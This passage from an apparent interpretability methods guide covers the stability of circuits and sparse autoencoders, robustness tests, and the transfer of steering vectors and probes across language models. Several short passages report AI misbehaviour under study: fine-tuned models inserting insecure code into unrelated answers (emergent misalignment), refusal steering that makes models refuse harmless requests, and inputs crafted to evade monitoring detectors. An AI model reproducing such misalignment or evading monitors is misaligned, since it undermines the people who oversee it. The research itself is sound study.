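$$J = \frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in at least one circuit}}.$$

The average overlap was 0.561. It was higher, at 0.790, for new datasets from the same kind of source, and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

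Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method differed only in the replacement value and in whether they summed effects across prompts or took the median. They returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that had three edges in common (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

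Some of the unstable circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the "John and Mary" task, every version of the method produced a circuit whose answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits that reproduce the behaviour well would be more worrying.

Part of the variation comes from the estimation method. When Méloux and colleagues measured patching effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical edge varied across prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the average effect.

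Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced this error by scoring edges better in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The usual refinement of EAP changes the input gradually from one prompt to the other, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The usual score is the total change of 4 times the average gradient of 1, which is 4. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, the actual change in the output. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, their circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's.

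Circuits still depended on prompt wording even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues separately identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over a similar mix of templates can be stable even if the model handles each template differently. The distinction matters when using a circuit. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

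Faithfulness scores for single prompts need similar care. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{\text{circuit's effect}}{\text{full model's effect}}\right|,$$

where the effect is how far the answer shifts between two contrasting prompts. If the model's effect is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, $U$ is 0.25. If they are 0.01 and 0.21, $U$ is 20, although the absolute error is the same. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts with tiny effects, so a large spread in $U$ does not necessarily mean that the circuit is unreliable.

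### What an overlap of 0.43 means

Suppose two runs of a method each return a circuit of 20 edges, and the circuits share 12. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different edges, so their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is 12/28, or 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of edges that each circuit shares with the other, because the index divides by all the edges found in either run. If the circuits shared 18 of their 20 edges, the overlap would be 18/22, or 0.82.

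The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, the simplest of which is chance. If both runs had picked 20 edges at random from 1,000, they would share 0.4 edges on average, for an overlap of about 0.01, and an overlap of 0.43 would be strong evidence of agreement. If the method had first narrowed the choice to the same 40 edges in both runs, random picks would share about 10, for an overlap of about 0.33, and 0.43 would be much weaker evidence.

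The overlap expected by chance is often too low a baseline, because some edges matter for almost any text. The overlap between circuits for different tasks is a stricter one. If the sentiment circuit also has an overlap of 0.43 with a circuit for subject–verb agreement, the overlap between the two sentiment runs may have little to do with sentiment. Wu and colleagues used this baseline on models that other researchers had trained with few non-zero weights. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount for one of the tasks. The greater overlap within a task may therefore only show that the models were reusing the same parts for everything.

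An overlap score is easier to interpret when the highest possible score is known. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 cannot have an overlap above 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. The index also counts every edge equally. If the eight edges that changed between runs were all close to the cut-off, the two circuits might still share every important edge.

### Autoencoders from different seeds

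Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed. Each SAE had 32,768 entries. Each entry has an encoder vector, which detects the entry in an activation, and a decoder vector, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so they used a matching algorithm to pair each entry in one SAE with its best available partner in the other. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

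The SAEs shared only 42% of their entries. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. In a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. Some unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of dictionary entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differed.

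Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to allow for unstable entries being active less often. Removing the unstable entries still did less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable entries were also more likely to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

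Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 had few stable entries, although the entries' descriptions could still score well. Seed tests can therefore reveal a failure that isn't apparent from description scores.

However, stability is not enough, since a method that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable but useless. An older SAE design had under 1% unstable entries but captured only 83 to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the study's main design. Good performance does not guarantee stability either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

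### Shifted and misleading inputs

New samples from the same dataset and new seeds cannot reveal a flaw that runs through all the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports an SAE entry that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The entry mainly responded to punctuation, because AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. New samples would show the same difference, so the entry would still separate the two groups. Testing it on other texts could expose the problem.

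Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used SAE entries with ordinary probes on raw activations. They used 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B, and made or adopted shifted test sets for eight of them. Three of these sets changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of grammar and logic tests. The SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary ones on the shifted sets.

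In one task, a single SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the entry did not respond to the French phrase. The translated texts showed that the entry detected the English phrase rather than the concept, which the English texts alone could not show.

The researchers also checked whether the probes had relied on irrelevant entries. Removing entries that another model labeled irrelevant raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the drop therefore occurred because relevant entries stopped working on the shifted texts.

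Misleading inputs are a harder test because someone chooses them to make the method fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes attacks on attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. The attacks use inputs built to change the map almost arbitrarily while the prediction stays the same. To test a sentiment direction, one could search for reviews that score as positive along it but that the model correctly judges negative, such as "Not even a brilliant cast could make this enjoyable". This test matters most for monitoring, where someone may have a reason to evade the detector.

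### Error or several valid descriptions

A method can give unstable results without being wrong. Two different results can both be accurate, just as a street map and a subway map of the same city can. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing an SAE's dictionary this way, as one useful division of the activations. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with there being several valid explanations but do not prove it. Results may also vary because the model really does different things on different inputs.

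Using more data or a better estimator helps to show whether variation in results comes from error. Braun and colleagues' steering vectors converged with a few hundred examples, so their earlier variation was sampling error. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased SAE training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%. Longer training alone seems unlikely to remove the rest.

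Another check is to compare which points each run's directions can describe in combination. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No direction appears in both runs, but each pair can describe every point in the plane. For example, the activation (3, 1) is correctly described as 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second in one run, and as about 2.8 times the first plus 1.4 times the second in the other.

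Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in real SAEs. Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they covered closely matched from run to run. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that unstable entries in a real model may not all have this cause.

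When several candidate circuits explain the same behaviour, testing more interventions can sometimes rule some of them out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the "A or B" model in which A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's normal behaviour. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit containing both.

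Sorting the results by input can reveal real variation in the model. If circuits match within each template but differ between templates, as Wu and colleagues found, averaging over more prompts will hide the difference.

The possibility of several valid descriptions does not excuse every unstable result. Each candidate description still has to work on new data and outperform a suitable random control. If several pass both tests, researchers should report them all, as Joshi and colleagues advise.

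### A minimum set of tests

The table gives a reasonable minimum for a study that makes a general claim about a model.

| Test | Minimum | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | 20 random networks, or random directions for an ablation | Scores for the real and random cases, and the p-value |
| New samples | 100 bootstrap datasets | Average overlap or similarity, its spread, and a baseline |
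| New seeds | Several retrained copies, if the method has a random start | Share of results that reappear, with the matching rule and threshold |
| Changed settings | Each important setting varied in turn | Every result, including the worst |
| Shifted inputs | One test set chosen in advance | Scores before and after the shift, for the method and a simple baseline |
| Misleading inputs | A deliberate search for failures, if the method will be used for monitoring | How the search worked and how often it succeeded |

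The 100 bootstrap datasets come from Méloux and colleagues, who tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. That threshold makes most sense for circuits of similar size, and it doesn't measure whether the circuit is faithful. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just under 0.05. Training 20 extra SAEs may take too much compute, but even one or two random networks can show whether the scores overlap. Shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations takes much less compute, though each control tests a different claim.

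Reports should also show how results vary across individual inputs, since an average can look good while many cases fail. A short record for the steering study by Braun and colleagues might read: "The study tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. On new samples, cosine similarity was above 0.99 with at least 200 examples. Across seven prompt formats, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and the average effect was positive for every format. About one-third of individual questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by behaviour. Varying the seed was not applicable, and misleading inputs were not tested."

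## How to test whether a method's results transfer to other models

The claim that the sentiment direction transfers to other models could mean three things. The procedure may transfer, so that averaging activations on positive and negative reviews gives a useful direction in another model. The finding may transfer, so that the other model also represents sentiment along one direction, or uses similar attention heads to move sentiment information to the end of the prompt. Or the tool may transfer, so that the direction computed in the first model also works in the second.

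Procedures, findings and tools need separate transfer tests. A procedure can succeed in two models that solve a task differently, and a tool can fail in a second model that has the same feature, because the models may store the feature along different axes. All three tests require a second model with different weights, since testing the same model on new inputs measures robustness.

### Repeating the procedure

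The procedure is the easiest to test, because a researcher only has to run it again on another model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models between English and Chinese. This worked in four model families, but the best layers differed a great deal. Some models responded only in a narrow range of layers, while others responded through much of the network. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows that the procedure can also work in a less usual kind of language model, which generates text by filling in masked words.

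Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, also found that results depend on the layer. They tried to make models refuse harmless requests, such as a request to name three jobs in computer programming, by adding a direction to the models' activations. This worked in nine of 11 models when they added the direction halfway through the network. In Qwen2.5-72B, it had no effect at that depth but produced refusals on every test prompt when added three-quarters of the way through. In Mistral-7B, it produced refusals on at most 20% of prompts at every depth they tried.

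In a fair test, researchers choose the layer and strength separately for each model, using different prompts from those used for scoring, and report the models in which no setting worked. Keeping the settings fixed can make a procedure look worse than it is, even on closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used the same protocol on an instruction-tuned model and a related model trained for reasoning. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in the first did not transfer cleanly to the second.

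### Looking for the same features and circuits

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. To test it, researchers need a rule for what counts as similar. Head 8.5 of GPT-2 small has no obvious counterpart in a model with a different number of layers, so researchers compare what the heads do. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads performing a given function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and could recur in models of other sizes. This supports universality at the level of algorithms but counts against it at the level of individual heads.

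Features need a similar rule. Two models could store sentiment along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and use it in the same way, because the order of the axes depends on chance during training. Researchers can check whether two features respond to the same texts instead of comparing their directions. Armstrong and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2025), who found SAE features that recurred across models. The natural baseline for this comparison is two SAEs trained on the same model. When Paulo and Belrose retrained a large SAE on Llama 3 8B from a new seed, only 30% of its features were shared with the original, so a low match between models may come from the SAEs rather than the models.

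*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked how representations changed in its main model, QwQ-32B, as the model reasoned about a block-stacking puzzle whose actions had unfamiliar names. The representation of each action moved towards an average over many different namings. The same shift occurred in four other models, where it levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. However, one of the four comes from the same Qwen family as QwQ-32B, and two others are versions of a single model, so they provide fewer than four independent confirmations.

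Other studies compare whole layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' activations on the same texts, with the averages subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

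High CKA is weaker evidence for universality than it seems. Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 models in *Convergence Without Understanding* and found an average CKA of 0.612. Versions of the same models with random weights scored 0.864, so much of the similarity may come from the architecture. CKA can also be biased upwards when there are few texts relative to the number of dimensions. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, applied a corrected version to small models. The highest CKA was about 0.2 between models from different families and 0.9 between two Llama models.

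Armstrong and colleagues report a much higher average, 0.84 at mid-depth. This bias probably doesn't explain the difference, because their score fell to 0.01 when they shuffled the text pairings. Their choice of texts may matter more. The texts came from nine domains, including mathematics and law, and any two models that separate those domains will look fairly similar.

Usama and Chang also compared layers before and after the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should generalise, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. This prediction is reasonable but still needs a direct test, because they did not look for the same circuit in two models.

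### Carrying a tool through a map

If two models have the same architecture, a researcher can copy a vector directly from one to the other. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical performance among closely related models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned and mathematical versions. Most swaps gave the recipient a useful part of the gain it got from its own vectors.

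Copying is impossible when the models have different widths. A direction from GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, while the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. The usual solution is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors this way in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model could be the source or the target of a tool, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

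For sentiment, the test had four steps:

1. Build a mean-difference probe in the source model from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.
2. Run the same unlabeled texts through both models and fit a map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Send the source's activations on the 100 labeled reviews through the map, and recompute the difference of means.
4. Test the carried probe on 500 new reviews in the target, and compare it with a native probe, one built from the target's own activations on labeled reviews.

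The map is a ridge regression, which chooses the matrix

$$W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_F^2,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the source's and target's activations with their averages subtracted. The second term discourages large weights. The researchers set $\lambda$ by checking how well the map predicted each text when they left that text out.

They fitted the general map on 5,400 ordinary questions. For another version, they added unlabeled texts of the kind the tool works on, such as 256 film reviews for sentiment. They also transferred the refusal direction and a correctness direction, which is used to pick the best answer to multiple-choice questions. They tested the correctness direction on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

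The three controls were a random direction in the target, a random direction at right angles to the native one, and a random source direction passed through the general map. The last tests whether the map turns any input into something useful.

### Measuring how much transfers

For refusal and correctness, the main measure was recovery, the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces:

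$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the result without the tool. Suppose a target model refuses 5% of harmless requests normally, 55% with its own direction added, and 32% with the direction carried over from another model. Its own direction adds 50 percentage points and the carried one adds 27, so recovery is 27/50, or 54%. A negative value means the carried tool did worse than no tool.

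| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal steering, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task texts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task texts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| General questions and similar texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
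| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Native sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the carried probes matched them once the map's training texts included reviews. The carried probes scored only about one percentage point lower when those texts included Yelp reviews instead of film reviews.

Recovery is unreliable when the native effect is small. If the target's own direction raises refusals only from 5% to 10%, and the transferred direction raises them to 8%, recovery is 60%, but a two-point error in the 8% figure would change recovery to 20% or 100%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore left out targets whose own tool barely worked. For sentiment, they reported accuracy instead of recovery because the native probe was weak in one model.

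The 110 pairs also amount to far fewer than 110 independent tests, since each model appears in 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole models, which gave confidence intervals two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs. The 95% interval for refusal recovery was 37% to 70% with the general map and 99% to 106% with task texts added.

A ratio of two effects can also change with steering strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared how models responded to steering in ordinary chat and when working as agents. This comparison tests robustness rather than transfer, but the measurement problem is the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength, so a measurement at one strength could have suggested that steering almost vanished or that it got stronger. Armstrong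 and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring refusals over a range of strengths and comparing the areas under the curves. Recovery was then 67% with the general map and 95% with task texts, so their main conclusion did not depend on one strength.

Transferring a tool to another model is mainly worthwhile when labels for the target model are scarce. Building a refusal direction only requires prompts sorted by category, and anyone who has them can build one in the target model almost as easily as transferring one. Transferring the refusal direction is therefore useful mostly as evidence that the models work alike. For sentiment, by contrast, a probe transferred using 10 unlabeled reviews was about nine percentage points more accurate than one built in the target model from 10 labeled reviews.

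### Why coverage predicts failures

A map can only carry a tool along directions in which its training texts vary. The coverage score measures how much of the tool this includes:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X,$$

where $\delta$ is the source tool and $I$ is the identity matrix. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and needs no labels from the target.

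Suppose the source has only two activations, the tool is (3, 4) and $\lambda$ is 1. Across the general questions, only the first activation varies, and its squared deviations from the average add up to 99. Then $S$ multiplies the tool's first number by 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99, and the second by 0/(0 + 1), or 0, which leaves (2.97, 0). The original tool has length 5, so coverage is 2.97/5, or 0.59. Because the second activation doesn't vary, the map can't be fitted to what it corresponds to in the target, and the penalty makes the map send that part of the tool to zero.

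If we add reviews that vary along the second number, with squared deviations adding up to 9, the second multiplier becomes 9/10, the covered part becomes (2.97, 3.6), and coverage rises to 0.93.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant texts, the expected angle $\theta$ between the carried and native tools satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

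The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. In the best case, where $\kappa = 1$, the average coverage of 0.995 for refusal with task texts keeps the angle below 6 degrees, while the average of 0.58 for ARC with the general map allows about 55 degrees.

The ARC case shows that "similar data" is too loose a description of the data required for a map. The general texts included 600 ARC questions, but recovery was only 16%. Those texts contained questions alone, while the correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer.

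Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery ranged from 0.45 for sentiment to 0.71 for ARC. For refusal, the relationship was almost a threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The choice of fitting data also accounts for earlier reports that maps fail on new subjects. Maps fitted to one domain explained 48% of the variation in the target's activations on new prompts from that domain. On the other eight domains, they usually did worse than always predicting the average activation. A single map fitted to all nine domains did about as well in each as the map fitted to that domain alone.

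Coverage is not useful for choosing the best source, however, because with the general map it had almost no correlation with how well pairs did at refusal. To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues inserted mapped activations into the target and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that changed the target's predictions least raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

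Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to a transferred direction's effect, so checking it alone could make a successful transfer look like a failure. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested emotion directions in models that process both images and text. In pairs involving Ministral-3, directions derived from text had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own directions after mapping, but they still shifted the target's predictions selectively towards or away from the intended emotion.

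### Why other studies found less transfer

The clearest negative result is in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a direction computed in the same model reduced this behaviour, while random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. Six of the 12 directions transferred from one model to another also reduced it. For example, a direction from Qwen cut the number of affected answers in Llama from 79 of 115 to 33. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length had at least half as much effect as the transferred one.

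Several differences in design, including the length of the directions, could explain why Armstrong and colleagues saw almost no effect from random directions. Syed matched the length of each random control to that of the direction being tested, and controls matched to native directions did little. The carried directions may therefore have been so much longer that a push of that size in any direction would disrupt the output. Armstrong and colleagues gave every direction the same length, scaled to the target's typical activations.

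The choice of outcome to measure also matters, because almost any disruption can make a behaviour less common, but random disruption rarely makes a model politely refuse a harmless request.

Syed also fitted maps to much less data, only 115 prompts, and used the final layer, where models correspond less closely. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps to 600 prompts from nine domains, the maps explained 27% of the variation at mid-depth and only 3% at the final layer. Syed's direction separates a fine-tuned model from its original version, and a map is unlikely to capture that difference unless its training data includes activations from both versions.

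Findings on model size also conflict. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that steering transferred for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that. But in Armstrong and colleagues' own tests, transfer to the two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering when the data used to fit the map included task texts, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer. The difference may come from the fitting data or from the measure, since Pinto notes that Agarwal reported win rates at a chosen steering strength.

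Usama and Chang tested whether probes that predict correctness transfer between models and found little benefit. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common label would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. But these probes predicted whether a model would get a question right, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used their direction to judge an answer already in the prompt. Having the answer in the prompt probably makes transfer much easier.

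The two studies agree more closely on causal influence. Armstrong and colleagues never used the correctness or sentiment tools for steering, so their results show that sentiment can be read from the target model, but not that the model uses it.

Uneven coverage could also explain a result that Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) report in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They transferred vectors that control which language a model writes in from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B. In the Bulgarian–English test, the smaller model's own vector succeeded 31% of the time and the transferred one 1%. Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text, as one would expect if the map between the models was trained on few examples of the others.

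The type of map can affect the results even when the data is the same. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) got its best results with a map that can only rotate or reflect the activations. Steering through this map scored 5.6 points lower than native steering on the study's faithfulness score. Ordinary linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results.

More elaborate tools transfer less well. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shortened the reasoning of related models with up to 235 billion parameters. The researchers also transferred a tool that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variation in the original model, but only 33% to 39% in two larger models. Armstrong and colleagues tested only directions and a linear probe, so their high recovery rates may not hold for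 whole SAEs or circuits.

### When a causal effect should carry over

A direction that matches the native one perfectly may still have a different effect in each model, because the effect depends on how later layers process it. Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to determine when an effect measured in one setting holds in another.

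The theory starts from a causal diagram and marks each part that might differ between the two settings. The simplest case is one in which measured factors $z$, which the intervention does not change, account for every difference that matters to the outcome. The effect of the intervention for a given value of $z$ must then be the same in both settings. If so,

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z),$$

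where $P$ describes the original setting and $P^*$ the new one.

Suppose subtracting the sentiment direction makes a model call 80% of plainly worded positive reviews negative, but only 20% of ironic ones. In the original test set, 90% of the reviews are plainly worded, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. In a new set, only half are plainly worded, so the expected rate is 50%. The researcher can calculate this without a new experiment if the 80% and 20% rates still apply.

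That assumption is safe only if the model is the same and $z$ includes everything that matters about the reviews. In a new model, the 80% and 20% could also change. To keep them, a researcher would have to assume that both models have a matching sentiment variable and that their later layers respond to it in the same way. A good map supports the first assumption, but testing the second requires an intervention in the new model.

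Recovery compares a transferred tool's effect with that of the target model's own tool, so high recovery does not show that the effect is the same size in the source and target models. With each model's own direction applied at its working strength, refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 50% in Gemma-2-27B to 100% in Gemma-2-2B. A direction transferred to both of these models could have 100% recovery in each and still produce very different refusal rates.

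The spread of results is therefore more informative than the average for claims about untested models. With the general map, refusal recovery averaged 12% when the target was Qwen2.5-7B and 81% when it was Gemma-2-2B. The overall average of 54% would have been a poor prediction for either.

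## How to compare and choose methods with the ratings

The table below rates six methods for studying how a language model judges sentiment. The cells contain measurements where they exist, because "high" or "low" would hide which model, texts and measure a researcher used. Most of the figures come from Tigges and colleagues, the comparison with random networks from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, and the accuracy of transferred probes from Armstrong and colleagues. "Not tested" means none of these studies includes a result for sentiment.

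| Method | Granularity | Causal influence | Robustness | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1 direction | 16.8% of verdicts on real reviews flipped (Pythia-1.4b) | 89% agreement with labels on web text (GPT-2 small); no significant advantage over 100 random networks (BERT) | 81.7% to 89.6% accuracy after transfer, against 89.5% for native probes (11 models) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 dictionary entry | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
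| Activation patching | 1 direction (mean difference) | 81.8% of verdicts on template reviews flipped (Pythia-1.4b) | 17.4% on real reviews | Procedure: 58.3% in GPT-2 small, patching at two words |
| Circuit discovery | 9 attention heads | 97% of verdicts on template reviews flipped (GPT-2 small) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steering vector | 1 direction | No figure; continuations of one review turned hostile (GPT-2 small) | Not tested | Not tested |
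| Distributed alignment search | 1 trained direction | 100% of verdicts on template reviews flipped (Pythia-1.4b) | 53.5% on real reviews | Procedure: 86% agreement with labels in GPT-2 small; tool not tested |

The probe has the fullest row, but its cells describe different experiments. A probe alone shows only an association, so the 16.8% comes from swapping values along the probe's direction, which is a form of patching. Of the two robustness results, the agreement on web text suggests that the direction still detects sentiment outside film reviews, while the comparison with random networks matters little to someone who only wants a detector. The transfer figures are for a mean-difference probe, and the higher one required unlabeled reviews to fit the map between models.

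The SAE row is nearly empty. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their entries. That figure doesn't belong under robustness because it is an average over a whole dictionary, and an entry for something as common as praise might be much more stable. To fill the row, a researcher would have to find an entry that responds to praise, ablate it and count the changed verdicts, then look for its match in retrained SAEs and in another model.

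For DAS, the 53.5% on real reviews is more informative than the 100% on template reviews. Tigges and colleagues trained the direction to flip verdicts on template reviews, so more template reviews are a fairly easy test. The drop on real reviews shows how much of the effect depended on the templates. The evidence in the transfer cell is weak because agreement with word labels does not show that the direction found in GPT-2 small has a comparable causal effect.

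Figures in the same column are comparable only if the models and texts match. The real-review figures for DAS, the mean difference and the probe direction all come from Pythia-1.4b, so they can be compared. The circuit's 97% comes from a different model and from templates, so it is not evidence that circuit discovery is better than DAS.

### Benchmarks that give different methods the same job

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models, prompts and measures. Its tasks include the "John and Mary" sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, but it has no sentiment task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A hidden test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

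One track tests circuit discovery. Each method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on, patching all the others. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit gap between the correct answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If the gap is 0 with everything patched, 4 in the full model and 5 in the circuit, $f$ is 1.25. One score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), averages $f$ over circuit sizes, so it rewards the extra 0.25. The other, the circuit-model distance (CMD), averages $|1 - f|$ and counts the same 0.25 as an error. CPR suits a search for parts that help the model answer correctly, and CMD suits an explanation of what the model actually does.

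On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, where 0 is perfect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scored 0.03, a version that ranks whole components scored 0.38, and a method that ranks connections without any intervention scored 0.42. The component version scored worse than EAP partly because the scoring rule counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes its circuits large.

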